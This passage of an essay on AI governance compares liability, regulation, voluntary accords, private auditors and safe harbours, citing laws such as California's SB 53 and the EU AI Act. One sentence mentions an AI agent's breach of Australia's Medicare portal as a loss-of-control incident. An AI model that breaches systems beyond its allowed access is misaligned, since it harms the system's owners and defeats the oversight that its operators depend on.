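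The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the cost of running either system. But Shavell thinks the law roughly follows this pattern. People mostly rely on lawsuits when a neighbour's tree falls on their garage, while governments regulate nuclear power and drugs heavily. Many risky activities are subject to both lawsuits and regulation.

### Forbidding an act and pricing it

Liability lets a company go ahead as long as it pays for the harm it causes. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers terms for this approach and two alternatives. Under a property rule, a person who wants to take something needs the owner's consent, and the law stops or punishes anyone who takes it without consent. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without asking and pay a price that a court sets. Inalienability means the law forbids the transfer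 even if both sides want it.

The $20,000 bond works like a price. If a data broker offered the provider $50,000 for the firm's customer records, the provider could sell them, forfeit the bond and keep $30,000. A criminal ban on selling the records is different, because a manager cannot pay off a prison sentence with the profits. Fines can also work like prices. If releasing a model a month early earned a developer $50 million, the maximum $1 million fine under California's SB 53 would be only 2% of the gain.

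TOTM's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a short commentary on the article, explains that property rules work best when the value is hard to fix in advance and the parties can easily bargain, and liability rules when the value is clearer but bargaining is difficult. A catastrophe fits neither description, since nobody can put a reliable price on it and no developer could ask everyone on Earth for permission. The practical alternative is for a public authority to give or refuse consent for the people at risk. The authority might decide badly, but a contract between a developer and its customers cannot give or refuse consent for people outside it.

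### A promise from six companies

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, each company should have four things:

- controls on what its models can do, including controls to stop them from hacking into other systems
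- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

These are sensible measures, but nobody can enforce them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding". The six companies posted no deposit, so each has less money at risk if it breaks its promise than the provider of the $2,000 database job does. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and how they should test.

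The accord may still do some good. A company that breaks a public promise risks embarrassment, and a victim's lawyer might cite the accord as evidence of what careful developers do. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and governments could later write those standards into law.

### What a government can add

The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign. A statute would also bind their companies and any developer that was not invited. This matters because an unsafe model from one company can harm people who chose a more careful company. Reid and colleagues identify similar gaps in the control of AI agents that interact with each other, and think neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close them.

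A government can demand information before there is a dispute. Courts usually compel disclosure only after someone has sued, and an insurer can question only its own customers. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that compulsory reports would also help insurers by giving them the data they lack to price the risks.

A government can also give a regulator the power to block a release before the model has hurt anyone. An insurer can refuse to cover a dangerous model, but the developer can release it uninsured. A court can order a company to stop, but the person suing normally has to show some injury, as the non-profit LASST is trying to do in its case against OpenAI. The power to block releases would be especially valuable to people whom no payment could compensate. Damages for a death go to the victim's family or estate, and after a pandemic there might be no solvent company left to pay.

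Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer earning billions would willingly pay $10 million a year, which is the expected harm from the 1-in-100,000 catastrophe in the discussion of punitive damages. The people exposed might still object, because they would bear the danger while the developer and its customers got most of the benefit. Experts can estimate the risk, but whether to take it is a political question. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, but they can't remove an insurer or a developer's board.

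### The laws so far

Governments have used only some of these powers on AI.

| Law | Status in October 2026 | Main content | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Auditors register; developers may choose to buy an audit | None for going without an audit |
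| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act: banned uses | In force since February 2025 | Bans certain uses, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Developers document their models; those with the most capable ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

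The American laws mostly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine the developer for not following it. None of these laws lets an official block a release. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor dropped this ban.

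California deliberately put disclosure ahead of liability. Schwarcz and Wolff recount that the governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that assigned liability for harm, and that state senator Scott Wiener described SB 53 as more focused on transparency. They approve of the change because they have doubts about insurers. But SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a serious, reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the law probably would not have required OpenAI to report its agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

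Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses. Fines rise with turnover, so a developer with €30 billion in turnover could owe €900 million. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI are an example of inalienability, because a willing buyer and seller cannot agree to ignore them. Compensation for victims mostly comes from other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

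### The case against regulation

Regulation is slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before it takes effect. If the length of task that agents can finish alone keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time. The EU's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to December 2027. Trout calls AI a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma: regulators know too little about a new technology to control it well, and by the time they understand it, it is hard to change.

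Regulators also have little evidence about which safeguards work, and Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. A regulator's mistake can do more damage because everyone has to follow the rule. An insurer that requires a useless safeguard may lose customers to a rival that does not. Trout likes market-based approaches partly because they allow this kind of experimentation.

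The companies may also come to control the regulator, a problem economists call capture. AI developers employ many of the people who understand the technology, can offer officials well-paid jobs, and may welcome expensive rules that keep out start-ups. Shavell accepts that interest groups influence which rules governments adopt.

These objections are strongest against detailed lists of required safeguards, which can go out of date quickly and give companies a lot to lobby over. They are weaker against a duty to report incidents, because the regulator doesn't have to know in advance which safeguards work. The objections also don't show that payment after harm is enough, because courts are slow and short of technical knowledge too, and in the virus example they would start work after people had died.

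### Mixed designs

Some proposals use private companies for work that governments do slowly or badly. Compulsory insurance, which Trout has modelled on nuclear power, relies on insurers' money and inspectors, but a legislature must require developers to buy it and decide which catastrophes it covers.

A government could instead require a bond as a condition of a licence. American coal companies must post a bond before they get a mining permit, and the regulator can use the money to restore the land if they don't. This is workable because the regulator can estimate the cost of restoring a hillside and see whether the company has restored it. The right size for an AI developer's bond would be much harder to work out, but the licence would help even if the bond was too small. The regulator could withdraw the licence of a developer that didn't buy a $1 million precaution, rather than demand the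 $2 billion it can take to make the developer buy it. Someone would have to check whether the developer had bought the precaution, and the regulator would need the legal power to shut the developer down.

Approved private auditors could do much of the checking, but California's new laws don't fix the problem Weil sees in letting developers pick and pay their auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors hired by the plants tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For other plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had inspectors re-check some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then polluted less. AI developers are unlikely to set up such a system themselves, because each can look for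 a friendly auditor. A government would have to assign the auditors or at least control how they are paid.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed giving private companies a larger role. (Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) Their scheme works like this:

1. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
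2. It licenses private regulators that it thinks can achieve them.
3. It requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators.
4. The private regulators write the detailed rules, inspect their customers, and compete with each other on price and quality.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

Private regulators could update their rules faster than a legislature, and a bad method would affect only some of the market. But they might also compete by being lenient, so the government would have to check them well. It can compare accident rates for ordinary mistakes, but catastrophes are too rare for that. If five developers under one private regulator each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in 20 years. If none happened, the regulator's record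 would look as good as that of a rival whose customers were a hundred times safer. The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires much of the technical knowledge it hoped to get from them.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from liability if it has met a stated standard. American law grants this protection unevenly. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that federal approval of certain high-risk medical devices blocks many state-law claims that the devices were unsafe. A year later, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not stop a patient from arguing that the label should have carried a stronger warning.

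Shavell's example shows how a safe harbour can make accidents more likely. When companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, the best standard is $70 of care, but the most dangerous company spends about $89 because it fears having to pay damages. If meeting the standard protected it from lawsuits, it would cut its spending to $70, and its chance of an accident would be more than six times as high. The regulator could make up for most of this by raising the standard to $86.12, but then the safest companies would spend too much.

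A complete shield makes sense only if the standard is strict enough to work without liability. Nobody has written such a standard for the most advanced AI models, so a legislature that granted the shield now would weaken liability without an adequate rule to replace it.
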